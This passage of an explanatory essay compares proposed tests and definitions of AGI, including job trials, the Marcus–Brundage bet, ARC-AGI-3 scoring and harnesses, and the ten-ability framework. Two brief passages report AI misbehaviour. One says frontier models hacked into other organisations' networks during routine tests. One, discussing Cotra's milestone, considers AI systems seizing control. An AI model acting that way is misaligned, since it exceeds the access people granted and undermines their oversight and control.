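4. The subject does the job and receives feedback throughout.
5. The AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

Ng gives the example of a call-centre job but only outlines it, so suppose the judge chooses a broadband company's support line. On the first day, a trainer hands over the manual, plays recorded calls and runs practice calls. On the second day, the subject takes forty calls, and a supervisor says it gives refunds too easily. On the third day, a storm cuts off half the customers, the manual doesn't cover storms, and the company changes its refund rule at noon.

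The judge puts several experienced operators through the same three days. Suppose they solve between 70% and 80% of callers' problems and make few refund mistakes after the supervisor's remark. An AI system that solves 76% is within their range. But if it still gives refunds too easily on the third day, it has not learned from feedback. The judge then has good grounds to fail it, which an exam on the manual would not have provided.

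Call-centre work may be one of the easier jobs for an AI system in Ng's test. Mann said in 2025 that Fin, a customer-service product from Anthropic's partner Intercom, resolved 82% of cases without a person. But Intercom built Fin for customer service, whereas Ng's test doesn't specify beforehand whether a system will answer calls or check contracts.

One success is still weak evidence of generality. A system that can do 60% of the jobs a judge might set has a 60% chance of passing a single test. If five judges set five unrelated jobs, its chance of doing all five is about 8%. Ng's announcement doesn't specify how many jobs a system must do, so a forecaster using the test would have to choose a number.

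Each run also takes days of human time, and developers can train for a job once the judge has used it. *A Definition and a Test for Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2020) rejects tests that need people to run them as too expensive and impossible to scale. This is a serious problem for a developer who wants to measure progress every week, but much less so for a forecasting question, which needs to be settled only once.

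### The ten Marcus–Brundage tasks

On 30 December 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was much more optimistic than Marcus about AI progress. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks and agree that success on eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. If AI systems can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At these odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. The announcement says that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and imply nothing about Marcus's.

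A panel that both men accept will decide, and it may take months and consult anyone it likes. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but developers may adapt a system to a task at modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The panel can also credit a feasible feat that nobody has bothered to attempt, which avoids the difficulty with the Atari game in the Metaculus question.

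The bet is still running, so none of the ten tasks has a final verdict. The closest public evidence is uneven, and much of it comes from AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares GPT-6 Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed, including these ten tasks. Marcus cited the tasks when Nvidia's chief executive declared that AGI had arrived.

| Task | Where it stood in late 2026 |
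|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its plot twists, jokes and characters' motives | Unsettled; a fair trial needs a film too new for the model to have read about |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Unsettled, though forecasters in early 2025 thought a similar feat almost certain before 2030 |
| Write biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without invented facts | Unsettled; Marcus called models unreliable at biographies around the start of 2025, but they have changed a great deal since |
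| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve its puzzles | Partial evidence; Astra scored 62.7% on the unfamiliar game-like environments of ARC-AGI-3 with a standard harness |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Unsettled; one clean brief would not show reliability |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Unsettled; OpenAI reports 57.9% for Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work |
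| Write Pulitzer-level books with little or no human help | Unsettled; the nearest evidence concerns much humbler fiction |
| Write Oscar-level screenplays with little or no human help | Unsettled, for the same reason |
| Make Nobel-level scientific discoveries with little or no human help | Arguable; an internal OpenAI model proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow |
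| Turn proofs written in ordinary mathematical language into a form that software can check | Partial evidence; OpenAI says Astra formalised the Navier–Stokes proof |

The strongest evidence is for tasks that software can score, but the mathematical results still fall short of the bet's terms. In September 2026 the Navier–Stokes proof was awaiting independent scrutiny. For the proof task, a note to the bet requires twenty successes on twenty papers from different areas of mathematics. This standard came out of a discussion between Ernest Davis, who first framed the task, and Daniel Litt, who had raised concerns about it. One formalised proof is far from meeting it, and a system that formalises each proof correctly 95% of the time would have only a 36% chance of doing so.

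For fiction, *Hurtling through 2026* considers whether an AI system can turn a one-paragraph request into a two-hour visual novel (a simple story game) as good as the trashiest ones on sale. The forecaster thinks it probably can with a good harness, but suspects that people did more of the work on most of the AI-made games now on sale.

Requiring eight successes makes the bet harder than it looks. Ordinary adults can do the first four tasks, legal briefs and code require experts, and the last four tasks are at the limits of human ability. A system that could do only what ordinary adults and experts can do would complete six. It could reach eight with the discovery and proof tasks, without writing a great book, but it would need to complete all of the first six as well. Most people could not do the last four, so failing the bet does not show that a system lacks general intelligence. One reader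 made this point in a comment on the announcement and told Marcus that he had probably got a good deal.

In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Forecasters on a related question gave a 96% chance that AI would do more than two of Marcus's proposed feats before 2030. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. These forecasts are now too old to be much evidence about the outcome.

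A published list like this stays partly open-ended because it gives the type of task but not which film, novel or game the panel will use. Developers can train a system to play thousands of games, but it will still have to learn the one the panel chooses. That makes the list much harder to prepare for than a benchmark whose problems are already public. The criteria for success also stay partly open, since there is no marking scheme for a prize-level book.

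Yet most of the tasks specify what the system should produce. The system doesn't have to deal with a client who wants the wrong legal brief or a colleague who changes the database its code uses. Only the scientific discovery clearly requires the system to find its own problem. The ten tasks test a range of difficult skills on new material, but a system could do them all without ever holding a job for three months. They therefore lie somewhere between a fixed benchmark and the tests that Mann and Ng propose.

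### Judges, employers and physical work

Critics first object that the difficulty of an open-ended test depends on how generous its judge is. The judge could set anything from a scripted job that most chatbots can manage to a week of work that defeats most professionals. Ng himself complains about judges in the Loebner Prize, where programs did well by imitating human typing errors. Expert judges could presumably make a similar mistake here, such as taking fluent prose for a good legal argument.

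Ng's comparison with professionals guards against a hostile judge, because if the professionals also fail, the job was too hard, but it doesn't guard against a generous one, because everyone passes an easy job. A better protection is to draw jobs at random from a long list like Nilsson's and use several judges. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But more judges won't help if they are all impressed by the same irrelevant thing.

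People who do a kind of work are probably the best judges of it. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a staff member tries AI agents on three tasks that people at Epoch had done, most of them close to his own work. He thinks researchers undervalue this kind of subjective judgement, given that benchmarks all seem to run into the same limits. He knows what good work at Epoch looks like, but he is only one judge, and he may be biased because the AI he is grading could replace him.

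Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) reduce the influence of any one grader by using more than 17,000 evaluations, in which workers judged AI work on over 3,000 text-based tasks from their own occupations. This shows that practitioners can judge AI work on a large scale, but not that they could do so for whole jobs, because the tasks come from a list and do not include months of changing instructions. The Remote Labor Index, which compares AI work on freelance projects with a professional's, also depends on human judges.

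Another problem with Mann's test is that employers turn down capable workers for reasons unrelated to ability, such as a lost budget or a manager's preference for a relative. If employers hire six in ten capable human contractors after a trial, an equally good machine would fail the test four times in ten. Employers may also keep a poor worker who costs very little, so a weak machine could pass unless the test fixes its price.

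Nilsson avoided part of this difficulty. MIRI reports that he first required machines to perform the jobs, but later asked only whether people had the capability to automate them, because many jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip manufacturing did. A tester can do something similar with Mann's protocol by comparing hiring rates. If employers hire 60% of human contractors and 58% of disguised machines for the same role at the same price, the rejections are weak evidence against the machines. This would take many trials of at least a month each, but it keeps the valuable part of Mann's idea, that the person who judges the work also pays for it.

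The third objection is that a computer-only test leaves out physical work. At least eight of the 22 jobs in Nilsson's sample, including dishwasher and farm worker, are manual. Ng gives the subject only a computer, and Marcus and Brundage dropped an earlier task about cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* argues that systems that match people on many tests still lack something, because being an embodied human is complex.

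Marcus and Brundage reply that they did not want their bet to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware. This is reasonable if AGI means ability at cognitive tasks, since a system that excels at them could otherwise fail because it lacked a good robotic hand. It is also reasonable for a forecaster who mainly cares about office work or AI research. But a pass would then show competence at digital work, and nobody should report it as the ability to do all human jobs.

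The exclusion can also decide whether a system passes. Suppose jobs done entirely at a computer account for 40% of all wages. A system that does all of them would fall short of Mann's 50% threshold if his basket covers the whole economy, but would score 100% if the basket covers only digital work. Mann says the exact threshold doesn't matter much, but a forecaster who uses it has to specify which jobs are in the basket.

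## The case for measuring learning ability and breadth

A successful three-month trial shows that an AI system can do a job, but not whether it worked the job out as it went along or had practised something very similar millions of times in training. Some researchers care more about this difference than about the result. They think a task score measures skill, and that with enough data a developer can train a system to be skilled at almost any task. They define general intelligence as either the ability to acquire new skills or competence across all the main human faculties. Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion but could not have learned draughts, which any chess champion could pick up in an afternoon.

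### A formula for intelligence

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", worked with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter to put the idea into mathematics. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that observes and acts. An environment is anything that answers its actions with new observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. The formula is:

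Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- Υ(π) is the intelligence of the agent π.
- Σ adds up the results for every environment μ that a computer could simulate, provided that its total reward is never more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which means the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
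- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit one has a weight of about one in a million.

An agent that does well in only one kind of environment gets a low score, because it collects little reward in the others. The formula has no terms for people, language or bodies, so in principle it applies equally to a mouse and a chatbot.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, mainly because of K(μ). To know that a program is the shortest one that simulates an environment, we have to rule out every shorter program. Some of these run for a very long time, and no general method can tell whether they will ever finish. The score also depends on the programming language. If a language has a built-in command for chess, the chess environment can be written in a few bits and gets an enormous weight. Legg and Joel Veness later estimated the score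 for simple learning programs by testing them in a sample of short random environments, but this is far from enough to settle a forecast about AGI.

### Chollet's definition

Legg and Hutter's formula rewards what an agent achieves, and charges nothing for the knowledge its designers gave it. François Chollet added that charge in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In plain steps, his measure works like this:

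1. Choose a range of tasks.
2. Record what the system already knows about them.
3. Count how much experience it gets while learning each task.
4. Measure its skill in situations that neither the system nor its developer has seen.
5. Give more credit if these situations are very different from the ones it practised on.
6. Divide the credit by the prior knowledge and experience it used, and average over the tasks.

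Two players might reach the same standard at a new card game, one after ten games and the other after 100,000. They would get the same mark in an exam, but Chollet would call the first player far more intelligent, provided that both started with the same knowledge.

His full definition uses the same kind of program length as K(μ), so nobody can compute it exactly either. He therefore built a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the ARC Prize Foundation now runs. In the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. Top models now score above 90% on both.

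### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The third version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which object the player controls or how to win. A language model learns from a short prompt that it is playing a game and should try to win. The games wait for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. They contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and require only basic knowledge, such as the fact that objects persist and can block each other. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

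ARC Prize published 25 of the 135 games as demonstrations and keeps the other 110 private. The private games are harder and use mostly different mechanics, so practicing on the public ones is less useful. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 of the private games, which it calls the semi-private set.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all.

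The score depends on how many actions the system takes. For each level, ARC Prize sets the human baseline, *h*, at the upper-median number of actions among people who finished it. *VISTA* (2026) reports that the official scorer gives a system that takes *a* actions a level score of (*h*/*a*)², capped at 1.15. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero.

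Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth contributes 5/15. Suppose a system matches the human baseline on the first three levels, needs twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%, even though it finished four of the five levels. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

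A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is much better than an ordinary person's result. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the logs of human players that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Testers scored zero on levels they didn't complete, while the baseline comes only from people who finished.

The scoring also leaves out thinking time. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that only actions in the game count, so a system can do any amount of computing before each move. ARC-AGI-3 therefore comes close to Chollet's idea by measuring how much experience a system needs in order to learn, but it doesn't measure how much computing the system needs.

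### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

The best model when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% under the revised scoring rules. Its score under the original rules was 0.25%, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported, because those rules used the second-best of the ten human players as the baseline and gave a system no credit for beating it.

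By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, nearly four times the previous record of 7.8%, set by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

Both runs used the same model and games, but the harnesses handle the model's memory differently. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and replaces older material with a summary when the record gets too long. OpenAI had complained in July that without these features GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again after every move. Turning them on raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

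The two headline scores for Astra also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but this explains very little of the gap:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting. With the Standard harness, it did better with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model that can't reason privately has to think in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

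Chollet rejects harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The Provider Adapter's memory features are general settings of this kind. The 99.9% score is probably also the better measure of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, since the human players could remember why they had made their last move. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies because it gives every model the same interface, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way.

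People have already confused the two scores. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that it compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. A forecasting question that asked for 90% on ARC-AGI-3 without naming a harness would have had two defensible answers on the same day. Newer scores have the same problem. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that Astra's successor reached 100%, which would be a gain of 0.1 points over the best Provider Adapter score but 37 points over the best Standard one.

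### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

Astra solved the games and learned them efficiently. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected even a system that could solve the games to need much more exploration than a person. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the foundation's Greg Kamradt says that the model effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

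But the foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games test a narrow range of skills. Their rules never change, chance plays no part, and each level has a fixed goal, which the player has to discover. Someone learning to manage a restaurant, by contrast, has to decide which goals matter and may not find out for a year whether a choice was right. ARC Prize says it made clear at the launch, before Astra's result, that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

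Training may also explain part of the rise. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Opus 5 was Anthropic's first model to come after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It worked out a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used. If he is right, part of the ARC-AGI-3 score reflects skill learned from training data, which Chollet designed the benchmark to exclude. The Witness result is at most indirect evidence about Astra, since it concerns Opus 5.

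ARC Prize intends to keep replacing its tests because it thinks the gap between AI and human learning keeps changing. This makes sense for research, but a forecaster would do better to use a named version of ARC as one criterion among several.

### Ten abilities

A system could learn a new game faster than any person and forget it by the next morning. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, therefore requires an AGI to match or exceed a well-educated adult across ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score.

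The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed by giving people many kinds of mental tests and looking for groups of scores that rise and fall together. The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that the psychologist Kevin McGrew lists 16 broad abilities, and that Hendrycks and his co-authors, including McGrew, left out six physical or sensory ones and formed their ten from the rest.

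| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find a warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
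| Long-term memory storage | Summarise a story from yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Describe an event without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Decide which flat shape folds into a cube | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 improved mainly in mathematics, reasoning, vision and hearing. It still scored zero for storing new memories because it learned nothing lasting from use after training. Developers often work around this by including a long record of the conversation in the model's input. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and argues that they hide the weakness, require more and more computation and fail on tasks that build on weeks of experience. The Provider Adapter's summaries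 look like the same kind of workaround. They help Astra remember a game while it plays, but they don't help it play better in later months.

The total depends on how the abilities are weighted. McGrew lists storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, but Hendrycks and his co-authors split it into two, so long-term memory counts for 20% of the score. People also do the grading, and different graders may give the same system different totals. The pass mark is higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests, since a score of 100% requires mastery of all ten abilities, and most graduates would fall short in at least one.

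The 57% score is for a model from August 2025 and is a poor guide to systems such as Astra. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still takes its frontier scores from the 2025 table. To use this definition now, a forecaster would first have to grade the newer models.

### What an average hides

GPT-5's total of 57% is an arithmetic mean, so a high score in mathematics can make up for having no lasting memory. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that general intelligence requires adequate performance in every essential ability. Fourati uses a version of the profile in which GPT-5's total is 58%, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

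GPT-5's published scores for the ten abilities, each out of 100, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their arithmetic mean is 57. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the scores, so it is zero because one score is zero. The table shows what happens if only the score for memory storage changes.

| Memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 0 |
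| 1 | 57.1 | 39 |
| 30 | 60 | 54 |
| 100 | 67 | 61 |

The arithmetic mean hardly depends on whether the system can form memories at all, but the geometric mean is too sensitive to the memory score. It jumps from 0 to 39 when that score rises by a single point, a change small enough to be a grading error.

Fourati avoids choosing between them by using a family of averages:

AGI(p) = (the mean of each score raised to the power p)^(1/p)

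With p = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores matter more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, and gets 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. Any zero score would make the result zero when p is 0 or below, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. His geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 depends on the number he chose, and would be zero without the replacement.

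Changing the type of average can greatly change an uneven system's score. *A Definition of AGI* warns about a system that scores 90% overall but cannot store memories. Fourati's measure would give that system about 38% if it had full marks for the other nine abilities. Fourati also observes that GPT-5's score of 24% is closer than 58% is to the 10% to 18% it scored on ARC-AGI-2, but this is weak support because the two tests measure different things and their scales need not match.

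Strict averages can also underrate people. A deaf mathematician would score close to zero for auditory processing, so a geometric mean would put her overall score near zero, although she is plainly a general intelligence. An arithmetic mean would lower her score by at most ten points. Before using a strict average, we have to decide which abilities are essential, and the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory doesn't specify them. There is a stronger case for memory storage than for musical judgement, because a worker who forgets everything overnight can't learn most jobs.

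A high threshold limits how much strong abilities can make up for a weak one in the average. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) forecasts when a company will release a model that scores above 95% in total. Even with full marks for nine abilities, a model would need more than 50% on the tenth, so a model with no memory would fail. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model above the threshold by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. He thinks that ordinary engineering can close most of the gaps, but that memory storage needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models.

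### Levels instead of a pass mark

In *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), Google DeepMind researchers including Legg proposed a scale that rates how well a system performs separately from how general it is. An "emerging" AGI is at least as good as an unskilled person across a wide range of cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. A "competent" AGI matches the median skilled adult on most of them. "Expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. In 2023 the team rated ChatGPT as emerging AGI, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow.

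With this scale, forecasters can say which level they are predicting, such as emerging AGI now or virtuoso AGI in 2040. But the team did not specify a set of tasks, so "most" is as undefined as it is in OpenAI's charter.

DeepMind's 2026 framework, from Burnell and colleagues, fills part of this gap with its ten faculties, but it compares systems with ordinary adults instead of skilled ones. Most adults know almost no tax law, for example, so a system could easily beat the median adult at it and still be much worse than the median tax adviser.

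### Whether human faculties fit machines

All of these tests except Legg and Hutter's formula measure machines against people, and critics doubt that human tests measure the same things in a machine. Melanie Mitchell's objection to bar exams applies here too, since a machine's abilities need not go together as a person's usually do. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination we would not expect in a healthy adult.

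A test can also measure something different when a machine takes it. Raven's Progressive Matrices asks people to complete a pattern of shapes, and psychologists use it to measure reasoning, since nearly everyone can see the shapes easily. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they read a description of the problems than when they looked at the pictures, so for those models the picture version partly measured vision. A similar dispute concerns the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that performance depends on perception, not planning. *ARC-AGI-3* disputes this because Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game when researchers gave it a handcrafted harness, so it could evidently perceive that game well enough. But Opus 4.6 still scored 0% on another game with the same harness, and one success doesn't show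 that perception is never the obstacle.

Supporters reply that humans are the only known example of general intelligence, so any other list of abilities would be more speculative. The list may also be less specific to humans than it looks. *AI Evaluation* (2014) observes that the broad abilities in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory seem to correspond to subfields of AI, such as vision and reasoning. Problems like the one with Raven's matrices are a reason to test a machine in several formats, because differences between its scores help show what is wrong.

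The reply works best if testers use the human list to decide what a system must be able to do, without requiring it to work as a person does. To test memory, they could tell a system a client's preferences in March and check in June whether it still follows them. A system that stores the preferences in a database would pass if it reliably looked them up and used them. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect such workarounds to fail over long periods, and a three-month test would show whether they are right.

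## The case against any single AGI test

The camps described so far disagree about where to draw the line for AGI, but they all think one is worth drawing. Their critics disagree, some because they expect nothing in particular to happen when a system crosses the line, some because they would rather watch for a different event, and some because they think AI systems crossed it years ago.

### Effects without a threshold

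Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AGI with the atomic bomb in their essay *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). Nobody needed an agreed definition to recognize the bomb, because it plainly worked and its effects were immediate. They argue that AGI's arrival would be just as obvious if it were that kind of milestone. Yet in 2025 people were already debating whether OpenAI's o3 model was AGI, while the economy had changed little.

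The argument rests on a distinction between what a system can do and what happens after its release. People care about AGI because of its expected effects on jobs, growth and the balance of power between countries. But a test has to examine the system itself, and a system's abilities are only loosely linked to those effects. Suppose a model reads X-rays as well as any radiologist. A hospital still has to connect it to patient records, get approval from regulators and settle who pays for a missed tumour. The same model might change medicine within five years in one country and hardly matter in another. On this view, nobody can tell on release day whether a model will transform anything, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments no immediate reason to act differently.

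Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar argument about danger. A system's capability is what it can do, while its power depends on the access and authority people give it. They think people can stay in control by limiting power, so no level of capability suddenly makes control impossible. Events in 2026 count against this part of the argument. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes several incidents in which frontier models hacked into other organisations' networks during routine tests. Nobody had given the models that access, so capable models can sometimes gain power that people haven't given them.

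In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, gives a reason to keep a threshold at human-level ability. Todd argues that an AI system with narrower abilities than a person remains a tool that makes people more productive, as electricity and computers did. A system that can do almost everything a person can is more like an addition to the workforce, and it could also do the research that improves AI.

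Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose a research project takes 100 days and an AI system does its share almost instantly. If its share is 90%, people need ten days for the rest. If it is 99%, they need one day, and at 100% no human work remains. Steady progress in ability could therefore cause a sudden jump in speed near the end. But this argument applies to one kind of work at a time. AI systems will probably automate software long before construction, and a new drug still needs months of trials, however quickly a machine designs it. Kapoor and Narayanan are probably right that no single level of ability would transform every industry at once, but a threshold could still matter a great deal within AI research.

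### Cotra's alternative

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts the risks of advanced AI, expects far larger effects from AI than Kapoor and Narayanan do, but she also tries to avoid the term "AGI". In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, she disagreed with the policy writer Dean Ball's claim that Claude Opus 4.5 more or less met OpenAI's definition of AGI, partly because the model could not run a profitable vending machine. But she didn't think the argument was very interesting, and wrote that the term "practically begs to be watered down".

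She proposes to forecast "a completely self-sufficient AI population" instead. This population consists of AI systems and the chips, power stations, factories and robots that sustain them. It is self-sufficient if "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" after every human dropped dead.

This condition is very demanding. To avoid shutting down, the AI systems would have to repair the power supply and the buildings that house their chips. They could make extra copies of themselves by using the existing hardware more efficiently, but eventually they would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres. They would also have to find substitutes when materials ran short. Cotra says today's systems clearly cannot do this.

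The milestone depends on how widely people use AI as well as on what it can do. If a model could run a power station but people still ran all of them, the AI population might not survive those people's deaths. Cotra sees this dependence on adoption as an advantage. She expects the companies that make AI systems and chips to automate their own work within about two years of being able to, so anyone who expects much slower adoption disagrees with her about the future. People who argue about the phrase "most cognitive tasks" may disagree only about what it means.

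She chose the milestone because she studies whether AI systems could take over the world, and AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Someone who believes AGI arrived in 2025 could easily find that forecast absurd, so she thinks the new milestone shows disagreements that the term "AGI" hides.

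Cotra's condition is much clearer than OpenAI's charter, but it is no easier to check, since nobody can remove all the people and see what happens. She expects an ambiguous period in which AI systems do most of the work and nobody knows whether the few remaining human workers are replaceable. Forecasters would have to rely on partial evidence, such as a chip factory that runs for a year without staff. The milestone would also be a poor warning sign, and Cotra says we should not wait for it before taking precautions, because AI systems might seize control while they still depended on people for physical work.

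### Claims that AGI is already here

A test for AGI can't help forecast its arrival if AGI already exists. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a co-author of a standard AI textbook, argued that the leading language models of the time were general because they could discuss almost any subject, work in many languages and attempt new tasks from plain instructions. They compared these models to ENIAC, which is now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though later computers are better. They would describe a system's intelligence on a scorecard with many dimensions instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. By March 2026, the physicist who coined the term "AGI" had also said that it was here, according to Semafor.

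A more detailed case appeared in Nature in February 2026, in an essay by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego. They define general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of ability, and treat it as a matter of degree. They argue that it doesn't require perfection or competence at everything, since no person has either. It also doesn't require thinking as people do, since an intelligent being from another planet would not need to. Chen and his colleagues argue that we should judge machines' intelligence as we judge other people's, by what they say and do. Language models hold conversations that pass for human, win medals in mathematics competitions, write working code and help with research. The four conclude that general intelligence is the best explanation for this record.

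In their reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accept that the models perform impressively but dispute nearly every step from there to general intelligence. They first argue that "AGI" originally meant robust and flexible competence, especially in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and his colleagues weakened that definition. They also count economic definitions among the later attempts to redefine the term. But economic definitions are not only a later development, since Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about taking over people's work.

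They also deny that high scores are good evidence of generality. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a version of the Turing test by exploiting conversational cues and inexpert judges. Like Ng, they object that developers train models for the benchmarks. The reply cites a medical study in which models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing, which suggests that they relied on shortcuts. The same models became unstable after minor changes to the data.

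The deepest disagreement is about whether behaviour is enough to show general intelligence. In their reply, Quattrociocchi and his co-authors point to pigeons that learned to sort photographs by whether they had people in them, including photographs they had never seen. Few of us would say the pigeons had general intelligence. They also describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The people and the models often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers.

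This experiment is a good reason to distrust a test that scores only final verdicts. It gives less reason to look beyond behaviour, because misplaced confidence is behaviour that a better test could measure. The reply also praises Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which counts only the rewards an agent collects and ignores how it works inside. If that definition is right, Quattrociocchi and colleagues need to show that the models fail at something, not only that their inner process is different.

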